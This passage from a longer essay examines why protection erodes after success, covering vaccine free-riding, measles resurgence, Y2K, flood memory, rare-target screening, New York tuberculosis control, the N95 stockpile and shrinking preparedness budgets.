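Free riding can start early. *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* (Bauch, Bhattacharyya and Ball, 2010) models a new vaccine against a measles-like disease, treating each year's newborns as a separate player. The first groups nearly all vaccinate because the disease is everywhere. Within two to five years, enough children are immune that self-interest supports noticeably lower coverage. If one group then leaves a gap, the next may have to vaccinate more to avoid an outbreak. Coverage swings widely from year to year when the disease is mild, but drops less when it is severe, and a few cases from abroad then help keep it steady. Bauch and colleagues chose vaccine risks that would show the range of possible behavior, so the two to five years is not a forecast for any real vaccine. The result does suggest that people can relax long before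 a generation has grown up without the disease.

Real parents are less selfish than the ones in the game. In 2013 Israel found poliovirus spreading silently and asked parents to give their children an oral vaccine. Most of these children were already protected by an injected vaccine, so the campaign was largely for other people's benefit. *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel* surveyed 1,015 parents and compared several game models with their choices. The best-fitting model assumed that parents cared about others, but that only some understood the campaign was meant to protect other people. A wider review, *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, concludes that free-riding motives are real, but that trust, social norms, legal requirements and misinformation also affect vaccination.

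*Statistical physics of vaccination* also describes a version of the game in which governments add public effort, such as information campaigns, clinics and staff. With little effort, the disease persists and may come in waves. With a moderate amount, some parents still refuse but coverage stays above the threshold, and with a lot, everyone vaccinates. This version matched the history of measles vaccination in Italy much better than one in which parents only copied each other. In the model, voluntary vaccination can keep a disease out only while the public effort continues.

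### Measles in Canada and the United States

Canada and the United States had both eliminated measles, and both have lost that status. A country loses it when the virus spreads without interruption for at least 12 months. Canada lost its status in November 2025, after an outbreak that eventually reached more than 6,400 cases (EconoTimes, *Canada Ends Measles Outbreak but Still Lacks Elimination Status*, 2026). The government declared the outbreak over on October 19, 2026 (Public Health Agency of Canada, *Multi-jurisdictional Measles Outbreak is Over*, 2026). By mid-November, Canada had gone 60 days without a new case (Alberga, *Canada makes progress toward measles-free designation as U.S., Mexico status revoked*, 2026). It needs at least 12 months without transmission to regain its status.

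The United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their measles elimination status on November 17, 2026. Announcing the decision, the director of the Pan American Health Organization called elimination "not a trophy that is won once" (Inquisitr, *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status*, 2026). *US Stands To Lose Measles Elimination Status* (Samantaroy, 2026) reports that the United States had 85 cases in 2000, the year it declared measles eliminated, and more than 5,200 in 2026 by mid-November. Most of the spread was among unvaccinated people (PBS News, *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status*, 2026).

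A drop of less than three percentage points in vaccination can turn shrinking measles outbreaks into growing ones. MMR coverage among American kindergartners was about 95% before the Covid pandemic and has fallen to 92.4%, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). With an R0 of 15, a perfect vaccine and random mixing, each case would infect about 0.75 others at 95% coverage and 1.1 at 92.4%. Samantaroy reports that coverage is below 80% in several Utah counties, where each case would infect at least three others under the same assumptions.

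It is less clear how much of this is complacency. Advisers to the World Health Organization divide the reasons for delaying or refusing vaccines into complacency, lack of confidence and inconvenience. Complacent parents will probably start vaccinating when measles reaches their town. Parents who distrust the vaccine may refuse even then, and parents who can't get to a clinic will accept it if somebody brings it to them.

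Exemptions partly explain why some children in the United States start school without all their required vaccines. In the 2024–25 school year, 3.6% of kindergartners had an exemption from at least one required vaccine, the highest rate in the federal data. Most of their parents had to request it, which suggests an objection more than forgetfulness, although in some states an exemption form is easier to get than a doctor's appointment. About 7.5% of kindergartners lacked full MMR vaccination that year, so exemptions account for at most half of that group. The rest includes children whose families missed a dose, had trouble getting one or never handed in the records.

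Ontario's chief medical officer said in 2025 that the outbreak was disproportionately affecting Mennonite, Amish and other Anabaptist communities, in part because many of their members were unvaccinated. Vaccination in some of these communities had long been low. If protection was never high there, its success can't explain why people neglected it.

So measles is clear evidence that an active defense fails when coverage slips, but weaker evidence that success made people careless. Complacency probably contributed, since few young parents in either country have ever seen the disease. Nobody has measured how much complacency contributed well enough to compare it with distrust and poor access.

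### The preparedness paradox and the year-2000 bug

The preparedness paradox is that when people prepare well for a disaster and little goes wrong as a result, many of them conclude that there was never much danger. The standard example is the year-2000 computer bug.

To save memory, many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could read 2000 as 1900. As early as the mid-1990s, cash registers at a food store in Michigan crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. The research firm Gartner estimated that the world would spend $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs. When January 1, 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people decided that the problem had been a hoax.

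The quiet New Year of 2000 was weak evidence about whether the Y2K bug had been serious. Suppose a quiet night had a 98% chance of happening if the bug was trivial, and a 90% chance if it was serious but programmers had repaired it well. Someone who started out thinking both equally likely should afterward put the chance of a serious bug at 48%, barely below the original 50%. More effective repairs would make a quiet night even weaker evidence about whether they had been needed.

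Comparing those who prepared heavily with those who did little is more useful, and it partly supports the skeptics' case. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea started late or spent much less, and that many schools and small businesses did little. They too had few serious problems. He argued that much of the spending was unnecessary and that many organizations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

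Defenders of the spending reply that these countries relied less on old custom-built software. American and British companies had also already found many of the faults, and suppliers sold the repaired programs everywhere. The low spenders may therefore have been free riders, and their good outcome doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had waited.

Some faults did get through. A hospital program in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. A ground system that processed images from American spy satellites also failed for several days. These cases show that unrepaired faults could do real harm, but they were much less serious than the power grid collapses some people had predicted.

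Both sides are probably right about different systems. It made sense to repair the programs that ran banks, payrolls and hospitals, because a fault there could spread or go unnoticed. It was harder to justify exhaustive checks on equipment that people could simply restart or replace. It can be true both that the bug was real and that some of the money was wasted, but a public that hears only about the waste may be reluctant to pay for the next defense.

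Some of the Y2K repairs also needed upkeep. One shortcut, called windowing, made a program read low two-digit years, often 00 to 19, as belonging to the 2000s and higher ones as belonging to the 1900s. This saved money in 1999 but only postponed the problem. In January 2020, some programs that relied on it failed because they read 20 as 1920.

Researchers avoided this puzzle on Bioko because the interruption let them compare malaria with and without the spraying. Most defenses don't allow such a comparison, and nobody would switch off a pandemic alarm for a year to measure its value. Records of near misses are the next best evidence. A sewage laboratory can make a much stronger case for its value by showing three outbreaks it caught early than by pointing only to ten quiet years.

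### How long people remember a flood

Floods are useful for studying memory because people can move, buy insurance or forget. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, proposed a simple model of a town beside a river, in which M is the town's awareness of flood risk. Between floods, awareness fades:

dM/dt = −μM

where μ is the rate of forgetting. When a flood comes, M jumps by an amount S, the shock. (The paper writes the jump and the decay as a single equation.) If the town does not raise its levees afterward, S equals F, the share of the town that the flood damaged. If it does raise them, S = αF, where α is between 0 and 1, because people who see a higher levee may feel that the problem is solved.

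Awareness therefore halves every ln 2 / μ years. *The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters* fitted a related model to the German city of Dresden and estimated a half-life of about 17 years, compared with 7 to 10 years in earlier literature. After 50 years, 13% of the original awareness would remain under the Dresden estimate and 1% to 3% under the earlier ones.

Suppose a flood damages 40% of a town. Without new levees, awareness jumps by 0.4. If the town raises its levees and α is 0.5, the jump is only 0.2. Awareness has a half-life of 17 years, so halving the jump has the same effect as 17 years of forgetting. That may be reasonable if the levee makes the town safer, but levees also decay in this model unless another flood prompts the town to raise them. Lower awareness also encourages people to build closer to the river.

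A defense that stopped every flood would add nothing to awareness (M), which would drift toward zero, because the model assumes that people learn only from damage. Di Baldassarre and colleagues based this assumption on interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas, 90% of whom named past floods as the main source of their awareness. Only 5% mentioned official information. If schools, drills or monuments can raise awareness more than official information did, people in a world with few disasters need not forget so fast. The model is a way of thinking about floods and does not test whether people forget.

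Flood insurance purchases come closer to testing whether people relax when no disaster occurs. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher tracked flood insurance in communities across the United States. The number of people with policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then fell steadily back to its earlier level over roughly nine years. In communities that had not flooded but were in the same television market as one that had, the increase was about a third as large. The insurance requirements that can come with federal disaster aid would not explain this smaller increase.

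Gallagher compared this pattern with models of how people learn. Someone with a full record of past floods should raise their estimate of flood risk only a little after one more flood, then lower it slowly. The observed jump and decline fitted better with a model in which people forget old floods or never knew about them. New residents may be part of the reason, since people who move to a town after a flood may not know it happened. If so, telling buyers about a house's flood history could be a simple remedy.

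Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied seven extreme floods in what is now the Czech Republic, from 1118 to 1845. They measured the height above the nearest river or stream of 1,293 towns and villages founded within 25 years before or 50 years after one of these floods. In the first 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground than before. In the next 25 years, they returned to about the old height. Fanta and colleagues conclude that memory depended on living witnesses and that warnings from grandparents did not replace it.

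The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The same rise and fall appeared both in the Vltava river basin, where the floods were best documented, and in the rest of the country. Fanta and colleagues argue that many of these floods also hit other regions, which is plausible but leaves the study without a clear comparison group. They also checked whether people had built 252 settlements inside the area that a once-in-a-century flood would cover. They found no significant overall difference between the periods before and after floods, although the trends over the centuries did differ. Founders may have known to build higher but not how high was safe.

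Some of them may also have remembered the flood and decided to accept the risk. A village needs water every day, but an extreme flood might come once in several generations. By the 1700s the population was growing and much of the safer land already had villages on it. Returning to the river may therefore have been complacent or reasonable, and we can't tell which from a village's elevation. The insurance study is less ambiguous, because insurance is worth about as much nine years later as it is one year after a flood.

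### Missing rare targets

People can miss a threat even when they still believe it is serious. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target in a task that imitated X-ray luggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to a summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

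In 1,000 images, that means missing 35 of 500 targets in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. Fewer targets get through when they are rare, but each one is about four times as likely to get through. This is acceptable to a defender who mostly worries about total losses, but an attacker with a single weapon cares about the chance that it gets through, which is highest at a checkpoint where nobody has found anything for years.

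Later experiments have repeatedly found the effect, including with letters, road hazards and medical images. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looked for several targets at once and did better on each one the more often it appeared. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, which makes the target even rarer than in Wolfe's experiment.

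*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that airport screeners missed as many as 95% of targets in some tests. In those tests, undercover teams tried to smuggle weapons and fake bombs past the whole checkpoint, so the figure reflects good concealment and poor procedures as well as the rarity of targets. The laboratory figures are a better guide to the effect of rarity alone.

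People miss rare targets for at least two reasons. They get used to answering "nothing there", so they answer faster and may stop before they reach the target. Their minds also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of the images, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, telling screeners that the threat is serious will not help much, because many of them already believe it.

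The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, among them slowing people down and having them work in pairs. The only one that improved detection was mixing in short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this also increased false alarms, which suggests that people became more willing to say yes without necessarily getting better at seeing targets. The extra alarms can still be worthwhile if a second look takes little effort and a miss would do great harm.

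Other studies report that rewards, stronger motivation and false feedback reduce the effect. False feedback means telling searchers they missed something when they did not, so it may stop working once they find out. A more honest method is to plant targets and tell searchers that some will appear. Many airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

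Threats in a well-defended world are rarer than even the rare targets in laboratory experiments. A screener who sees one target in every 100 images gets some practice every day, but someone watching for a new pandemic virus might wait ten years for a real one. No experiment has run that long, so applying the 30% miss rate to such a case would be a guess. Software doesn't get bored, but the people who supervise it may come to trust it too much. Planting test samples is one of the few ways to find out, before an attack, whether the people or software on watch would detect it.

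## How budgets shrink after a crisis

Officials can stop paying for protection without underrating the threat. New York City's health department traces the contacts of tuberculosis (TB) patients and treats any who are infected before they become ill. In *The return on investment of TB contact tracing in New York City*, Goldwater, Harris and colleagues (2026) estimate that tracing 3,250 contacts prevented 64 cases and returned $1.95 for every dollar spent. Those 64 people don't know that the program kept them from becoming ill, so none of them will defend it at a budget hearing. The program's cost appears in the budget every year, and it competes for money with schools and fire stations, whose users would notice a closure immediately.

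An elected official can gain from a cut even when the city loses. Suppose a program costs $1 million a year and stops an outbreak that would otherwise strike in 4% of years and cost $100 million. The program prevents an average of $4 million of damage a year, four times its cost. But a mayor who cancels it at the start of a four-year term has $4 million to spend on things voters can see, and an 85% chance of finishing the term before an outbreak strikes and leaving any later one to a successor.

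Inflation can also shrink a budget that nobody votes to cut. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the core budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021. Prices rose by about a fifth in that decade, so a level budget would have lost about a sixth of its buying power.

### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides the best-known evidence that voters encourage this. It compares presidential votes in about 3,100 US counties, in the five elections from 1988 to 2004, with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. Relief spending was mostly payments to victims, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes.

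Their basic model is

V = c + t + β₁D + β₂R + β₃P + β₄V′

where V is the share of the county's vote that went to the president's party and V′ is its share in the previous election. D, R and P are damage, relief and preparedness spending per person, on a logarithmic scale. The terms c and t absorb whatever is constant about a county and whatever affected the whole country in that year. The model therefore asks whether the president's party gained in counties where spending rose more than elsewhere.

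Relief spending did win votes. In the fuller version of the model, which also includes earlier preparedness spending, the estimate for relief, β₂, is 0.454. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would gain the party about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimate for preparedness, β₃, is −0.136, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its standard error gives a 95% range of about −0.34 to 0.07, so an effect as large as the one for relief is very unlikely.

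Healy and Malhotra also found that counties that received more preparedness spending later suffered less damage. They estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 in damage within one election cycle and about $15 over the life of the investment. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

The $15 estimate is often quoted without its uncertainty. The standard error alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. The estimate also assumes that preparations lose 6% of their value each year, a rate taken from factory equipment, but skills or stored supplies may decay faster. It is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, so the next project on the list would probably return less. Even $3 would be a good return, but it would make the neglect look less extreme.

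It is less clear why voters ignored preparedness. Healy and Malhotra found no reward for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which suggests that delayed benefits, which arrive under a later president, were not the only reason. Larger projects earned no reward either. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris, so they may be indifferent to public works in general, before or after a disaster. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward a president for grants to strengthen their own roofs.

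The study is also observational. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief, and although the model adjusts for past votes, officials may have sent money where they already expected to gain. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish incumbents for severe weather damage but react far more to what officials do about it. Voters therefore seem more attentive than the word "myopic" suggests, though their attention is still on the response.

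Governments may be able to make preparedness more popular. In the late 1990s, a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 to $1 million each to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in participating counties than in others. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The program was later credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

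A disaster can raise interest in prevention for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection the top concern. The real drop was probably smaller because the two questions differed, and some of the repairs were under way by then. Hurricane Betsy had led to a federal levee project in 1965. Its completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, three years after Katrina.

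### Tuberculosis in New York

TB control is a harder test of maintenance than flood control, because it requires ongoing work against a disease that has never gone away. Patients must take several drugs for months, long after they feel better. If they stop early, the surviving bacteria can become resistant and spread to other people.

In his editorial *The U-shaped Curve of Concern*, Reichman (1991) described a pattern he had first named in 1972. When a program succeeds, the need for it looks less pressing, its money goes elsewhere and the disease returns. Spending on TB in New York fell from about $40 million a year between 1968 and 1973 to between $23 million and $25 million in 1978. Prices had risen by about two thirds since 1970, so the real cut was close to two thirds. The federal government had replaced its TB grants with general health grants that states could spend on other things.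 The city nearly went bankrupt in the mid-1970s, and in 1979 the state ended a contract that had paid for half of the program.

Reported tuberculosis cases reached their lowest point in 1978, so the cuts seemed harmless at first. By 1992, cases had nearly tripled to 3,811, according to *Control of tuberculosis in large cities in developed countries*. The fiscal crisis hit under Mayor Abraham Beame, and the epidemic peaked under David Dinkins, two mayors later.

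The cuts were only one cause. HIV, which makes a TB infection much more likely to turn into illness, reached the city in the same years, and homelessness and crowded jails helped TB spread. *Essential Components of a Public Health Tuberculosis Prevention, Control, and Elimination Program* lists HIV, immigration, poor infection control and reduced funding as causes of the national resurgence, without ranking them.

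But HIV doesn't explain why patients dropped out of treatment. *Resurgent tuberculosis in New York City* (Brudney and Dobkin, 1991) followed 224 TB patients admitted to a large public hospital in 1988. The hospital discharged 178 of them on treatment and lost track of 159. Within a year, 48 were back with active TB. A citywide survey in 1991, described in CDC's *TB Notes* (2000), found that 19% of TB samples were resistant to the two main drugs. Half of the patients had been treated before, and a third of those had the resistant form.

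Funding then returned, with federal TB grants rising from $9 million in 1991 to $73 million in 1993 and $117 million in 1994. New York hired outreach workers to watch patients take their pills, opened clinics in the evenings and had the program's director review every case. Cases began falling in 1993, and multidrug-resistant cases fell from 441 in 1992 to 38 in 1998. The decline started before effective combination drugs for HIV arrived in 1996, which is good evidence that the program made a large difference.

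*Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London* (Hayward and Coker, 2000) reports that officials recognized the need for action in 1987 but had no clear plan until 1992, and that the epidemic had cost more than $1 billion by 1995. The cuts also saved a substantial amount, although people often describe the yearly saving as modest. If real spending stayed at its 1978 level through the 1980s, the cuts would have saved roughly $90 million a year in 1992 prices, or about $1.1 billion over 12 years. Financially, the cuts may have come close to breaking even. The better argument against them is that thousands more people fell ill, some with a form of TB that was very hard to cure.

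New York has since repeated the first half of the pattern. Frieden (2007), in *Protecting Americans from the Rising Threat of Drug Resistant Tuberculosis*, told the US Senate that the city's CDC grant for TB had fallen from almost $30 million in 1996 to $13.8 million, or about a third of its 1996 value after inflation. Frieden had run the city's TB program during the epidemic and was by then its health commissioner. "The greatest enemy to TB control is complacency," he said. The city's own contribution also fell, from $16.43 million in 2007, adjusted for inflation, to $8.59 million in 2018, according to the Treatment Action Group (2018), a campaign organization that blamed the cuts for a recent rise in cases.

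This time the epidemic did not return, at least for many years. *New York City Annual Tuberculosis (TB) Summary 2025* (Angulo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that cases fell another 57% between 2004 and 2020. The rise that worried the Treatment Action Group, from 556 cases in 2016 to 608 in 2017, reversed the next year. Fewer patients need fewer outreach workers, so some of the cuts were justified in the sense described in the previous section. The program also kept its core, including supervised treatment, as it shrank.

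Cases then rose from 444 in 2020 to 832 in 2024 and fell to 743 in 2025. The 2020 figure was probably an undercount, because people avoided clinics during the pandemic. About 90% of patients in 2025 were born outside the United States, and half of those had arrived within the previous five years. Migration and missed diagnoses may explain the increase at least as well as the old budget cuts.

### The masks that nobody replaced

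The Strategic National Stockpile is the US government's reserve of emergency medical supplies. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, it sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles, according to ProPublica. CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* reports two shipments totaling more than 98 million. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* explains that the government had bought this protective gear with emergency money that Congress approved in 2007 and 2009. When that money ran out, there was no regular budget to replace the masks.

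In mid-2009, manufacturers began urging the government to refill its stockpile. In 2011, the Obama administration asked Congress for $655 million for the whole stockpile, up from less than $600 million the year before. Congress made no large increase until March 2020, when it added $17 billion in two Covid relief bills. By then the health secretary, Alex Azar, had told the Senate that the stockpile had 30 million masks and that the country needed at least 300 million. The Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books* puts the number of N95s at about 12 million, so Azar's 30 million may include simpler masks.

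The people in charge had not forgotten about pandemics. The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020) reports that, with about $600 million a year, they gave priority to lifesaving drugs and equipment. That was reasonable given what they knew, because hospitals buy masks in ordinary times and factories can make more, while a drug for anthrax has almost no other buyer. The weakness in this reasoning was that every country would want masks in the same month.

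Even so, a modest reserve would have been affordable. If masks keep for five years, maintaining a stock of 100 million, the government's original target, would take 20 million new masks a year. At an assumed price of a dollar each, they would cost $20 million, or about 3% of the stockpile's budget. The reserve would have covered only a third of what Azar said the country needed, but it would have given hospitals some time.

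Hospitals had the same difficulty with their own reserves. HICprevent's *As 2009 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals face 'sticker shock'* reports that the masks they had bought for the 2009 pandemic were expiring five years later, and that replacing them could cost many millions of dollars. In the upkeep model, a stockpile lapses at about 20% a year unless somebody keeps buying replacements, even though it looks like a passive defense.

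### Federal grants to states and hospitals

After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress began paying states to prepare for health emergencies. One program supports public health departments by paying for laboratories, disease monitoring and emergency planning. It has 62 recipients, including all 50 states, according to the advocacy group Trust for America's Health (2025). A second program supports hospitals and ambulance services.

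The two programs awarded roughly $1 billion in 2002 and $1.4 billion in 2003. *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, puts the total for fiscal year 2024 at almost $900 million.

| Fiscal year | Awarded at the time | In 2024 prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | about $1.0 billion | about $1.8 billion |
| 2003 | about $1.4 billion | about $2.3 billion |
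| 2024 | almost $0.9 billion | almost $0.9 billion |

The real value fell by about half from 2002, or by about 60% from 2003, mostly because of inflation. In between, Congress added large one-off grants for the 2009 influenza, Ebola, Zika and Covid, but each of these ran out. A health department can use emergency money to buy test kits and hire temporary staff, but can't easily use it to offer long-term jobs.

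How much protection the states lost is harder to say. Some of the early money paid for laboratories and radio systems that a state has to buy only once, so the grants could fall somewhat without a lapse. But salaries and training are recurring expenses. In *Hospital Preparedness Program / Health Care Readiness and Recovery (HCRR)* (2026), Trust for America's Health asks Congress for $500 million for the hospital program in 2027, about what the program received in 2003, before adjusting for inflation.

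After inflation, CDC's overall core budget is about where it was before the pandemic. It rose in 2022 and 2023 and is $9.227 billion for 2026. But prices have risen by about a fifth since 2021, so the 2026 budget is worth roughly $7.6 billion in 2021 dollars, well within the range of the previous decade.

### Withdrawal in 2025 and 2026

For 2027, the Trump administration has proposed a core CDC budget of $5.485 billion, a reduction of about 40%. Part of the reduction comes from moving programs to other agencies, so the real cut would be smaller, but the proposal would also eliminate some programs. Healthbeat (2025) reports that the White House has also called the hospital preparedness program wasteful. Texas received more than $20 million from the program in 2025. A spokesperson said the state probably could not fill any gap in federal funding soon because its budget was already set through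 August 2027.

Congress has resisted some of this, and CDC's core budget for 2026 is only 0.2% below the previous year's. But protection can weaken even when the budget holds steady. Trust for America's Health's *Preparedness for Public Health Emergencies at Risk* (2026) describes deep cuts to federal staff and the termination of grants, which an administration can carry out without Congress cutting the total.

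The United States has also left WHO and closed its foreign aid agency, USAID. Other rich countries have cut aid too. *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), which announced the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's latest report in May, puts worldwide development assistance at its lowest since 2009. WHO and the World Bank created the board in 2018, after the West African Ebola epidemic, to check whether countries were keeping their promises to prepare.

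The board concludes that the world is no safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago. It finds that new programs have helped, but that the risk has grown faster than the investment. Its clearest evidence is that vaccines took 17 months to reach low-income countries during Covid and almost two years during the mpox emergency. However, the two diseases are very different, and part of the delay came from regulation and supply disputes, so money alone would not have removed it. The board's mandate ends in 2026, and it wants governments to set up a permanent replacement.

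*Panic, Neglect, Repeat* (2026), by Victor Dzau, president of the National Academy of Medicine, reviews a report that appeared during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. By May 24, the outbreak was believed to have caused more than 1,000 cases and more than 100 deaths. The available tests failed to detect the rare Bundibugyo virus behind it, so the virus spread unnoticed for some time. No vaccine or specific treatment existed.

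Dzau sees a familiar pattern of budgets shrinking after a crisis. After the West African epidemic of 2014, a commission proposed that the world spend $4.5 billion a year on preventing pandemics. WHO set up a contingency fund to send money to outbreaks quickly, and governments and donors founded several other bodies, including one to develop vaccines. Some of this worked, and the more common Zaire strain of Ebola now has a vaccine. But defenders were less prepared for other strains, which had frightened them less. WHO's fund also relies on donors to refill it, so the cuts in aid put it at risk just as demand rises.

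Dzau blames the slow response partly on disarray in global health funding. He doesn't estimate how much smaller the outbreak would have been without the American cuts. A test that misses a rare virus would also have missed it with more funding. The cuts more plausibly affected the response after the virus was identified, when responders needed staff and supplies in the field.

"Panic and neglect" describes the mask stockpile well but fits the American withdrawal from WHO poorly, because there the crisis itself helped turn people against the institutions that were supposed to protect them. People still remembered Covid, and the administration gave WHO's handling of the pandemic as one of its reasons for leaving. The Monitoring Board finds that both Ebola and Covid damaged trust in government.

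Defenders should respond differently to neglect than to deliberate cuts. When a program loses money because nobody is paying attention, it helps to link its budget to inflation, fund replacements along with the first purchase, or publicize the outbreaks it caught early. None of this will persuade a government that thinks the program is wasteful or harmful. Reminders of the last crisis could even make matters worse if people remember closed schools. Supporters then have to win the argument or an election. In the meantime, a program with several independent funders can survive the loss of one.

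New York's first collapse had several causes. The federal government deliberately let states choose how to spend their health money, the state ended its contract, and the nearly bankrupt city could do little to replace the lost money. The causes also varied among the malaria programs described earlier, some of which ended when a foreign donor left, while others faded after success.

### Whether preparedness deserves more money

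REPPARE, a research group at the University of Leeds, disputes the view that shrinking pandemic budgets are mostly a loss. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparedness would cost about $31 billion a year worldwide. REPPARE argues that the evidence behind such funding requests is weak. In its view, much of the apparent increase in outbreaks comes from better tests and reporting, which reveal small outbreaks that nobody would have noticed in 1970. It also argues that money for a possible pandemic may come at the expense of diseases that kill people every year.

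Both arguments have some merit. Outbreak counts will rise as laboratories improve, even if the danger stays the same. TB is again the leading infectious killer worldwide, so moving nurses from TB clinics to pandemic planning could easily lead to more deaths. If REPPARE is right about the risk, some of the decline since the early 2000s is a justified cut.

The critique is weaker as an argument for spending little. A pandemic like Covid does so much damage that preparing can be worthwhile even if the risk is constant. Past outbreaks are also a poor guide to the threat of a virus built on purpose, which is the danger that most worries advocates of a defense-dominant world. The critique does support choosing measures that are useful every year. A laboratory that tests for TB on ordinary days keeps its staff in practice, and patients would miss it if it closed.

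### Spending that lasted

Some crisis spending does last. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration two months after the September 11 attacks. Twenty-five years later, the agency still screens airline passengers across the country on a budget of more than $10 billion a year, even though for most of that time no attack on the scale of 2001 reminded people why it was created.

The same crisis also led to the main federal program of homeland security grants to states, which shrank from about $1.7 billion in 2004 to less than $400 million in 2024, even before adjusting for inflation. Both programs began with the same attacks and public fear, so the size of the original shock can't explain why only one program's funding lasted.

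| Spending | How it is paid for | Who notices a cut at once | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airport screening | Yearly budget, partly from a fee on tickets | Passengers, airlines, a large workforce | Lasted |
| State homeland security grants | Yearly budget | State officials | Shrank by more than three quarters |
| State and hospital health grants | Yearly budget plus emergency money | State officials, hospital planners | Real value fell by half or more |
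| N95 masks | Emergency money | Almost nobody | Not replaced |
| New York TB control in the 1970s | City, state and federal budgets | Patients, many of them poor | Collapsed |

Visibility helps explain which budgets shrink after a crisis. Healy and Malhotra note that airport security is far easier to see than most preparation for natural disasters. A politician who closed a checkpoint would also take a personal risk, because everyone would know whom to blame for the next hijacking. Voters would find it much harder to trace an outbreak to a laboratory post that a state left vacant six years earlier.

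But visibility protects a budget only if the people who notice a cut have influence. TB patients in New York knew when a clinic had closed, but many were homeless or addicted to drugs, and the city didn't treat their disease as urgent until drug-resistant TB began spreading through hospitals. Airline passengers have more influence because they are richer and more likely to vote, and because airlines need them to feel safe.

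The screening program is also harder to cut because a dedicated fee on each ticket pays for part of it and federal law requires it. Neither protects it completely, and Congress now diverts some of the fee to other purposes. Still, someone would have to decide to end the program, while the mask stockpile disappeared without any such decision.

These are only five programs, and a different selection might show another pattern. Lasting funding also doesn't always buy much protection. Airport screeners did badly in the undercover tests described earlier, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that the country may spend too much on airline security. Visible spending can also displace less visible spending. Federal spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 to $0.53 per person between the election cycles of 2000 and 2004, the year before Hurricane Katrina, apparently because priorities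 had shifted to terrorism. When grants to fire departments are included, most of them related to terrorism, total preparedness spending doubled from $1.75 to $3.55 per person.

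## New systems that arrive unprotected

In the upkeep model, long-run protection depends partly on how many new systems arrive protected, and many do not. Builders finish schools without air filters, companies release programs with undiscovered flaws, and shops sell internet-connected baby monitors with poor security.

The makers of these systems often have little reason to protect them. In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai spread to about 600,000 devices, mostly cameras and home routers, by trying around 60 factory-set logins. That October, attackers used such devices to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, with traffic, and many people could not reach Twitter or Netflix. The cameras kept working, so their owners had little reason to complain and the manufacturers lost few sales. A new biology laboratory raises a similar problem, because an escaped virus would mostly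 harm people with no connection to the laboratory.

Software is the easiest place to study this, because programmers keep a dated record of nearly every change they make.

### How long flaws stay in code

If programmers repair the flaws people find and leave the rest of a program alone, it should slowly run out of flaws. In the early 2000s it wasn't clear that this happened. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, as if there were too many for the repairs to make a noticeable difference.

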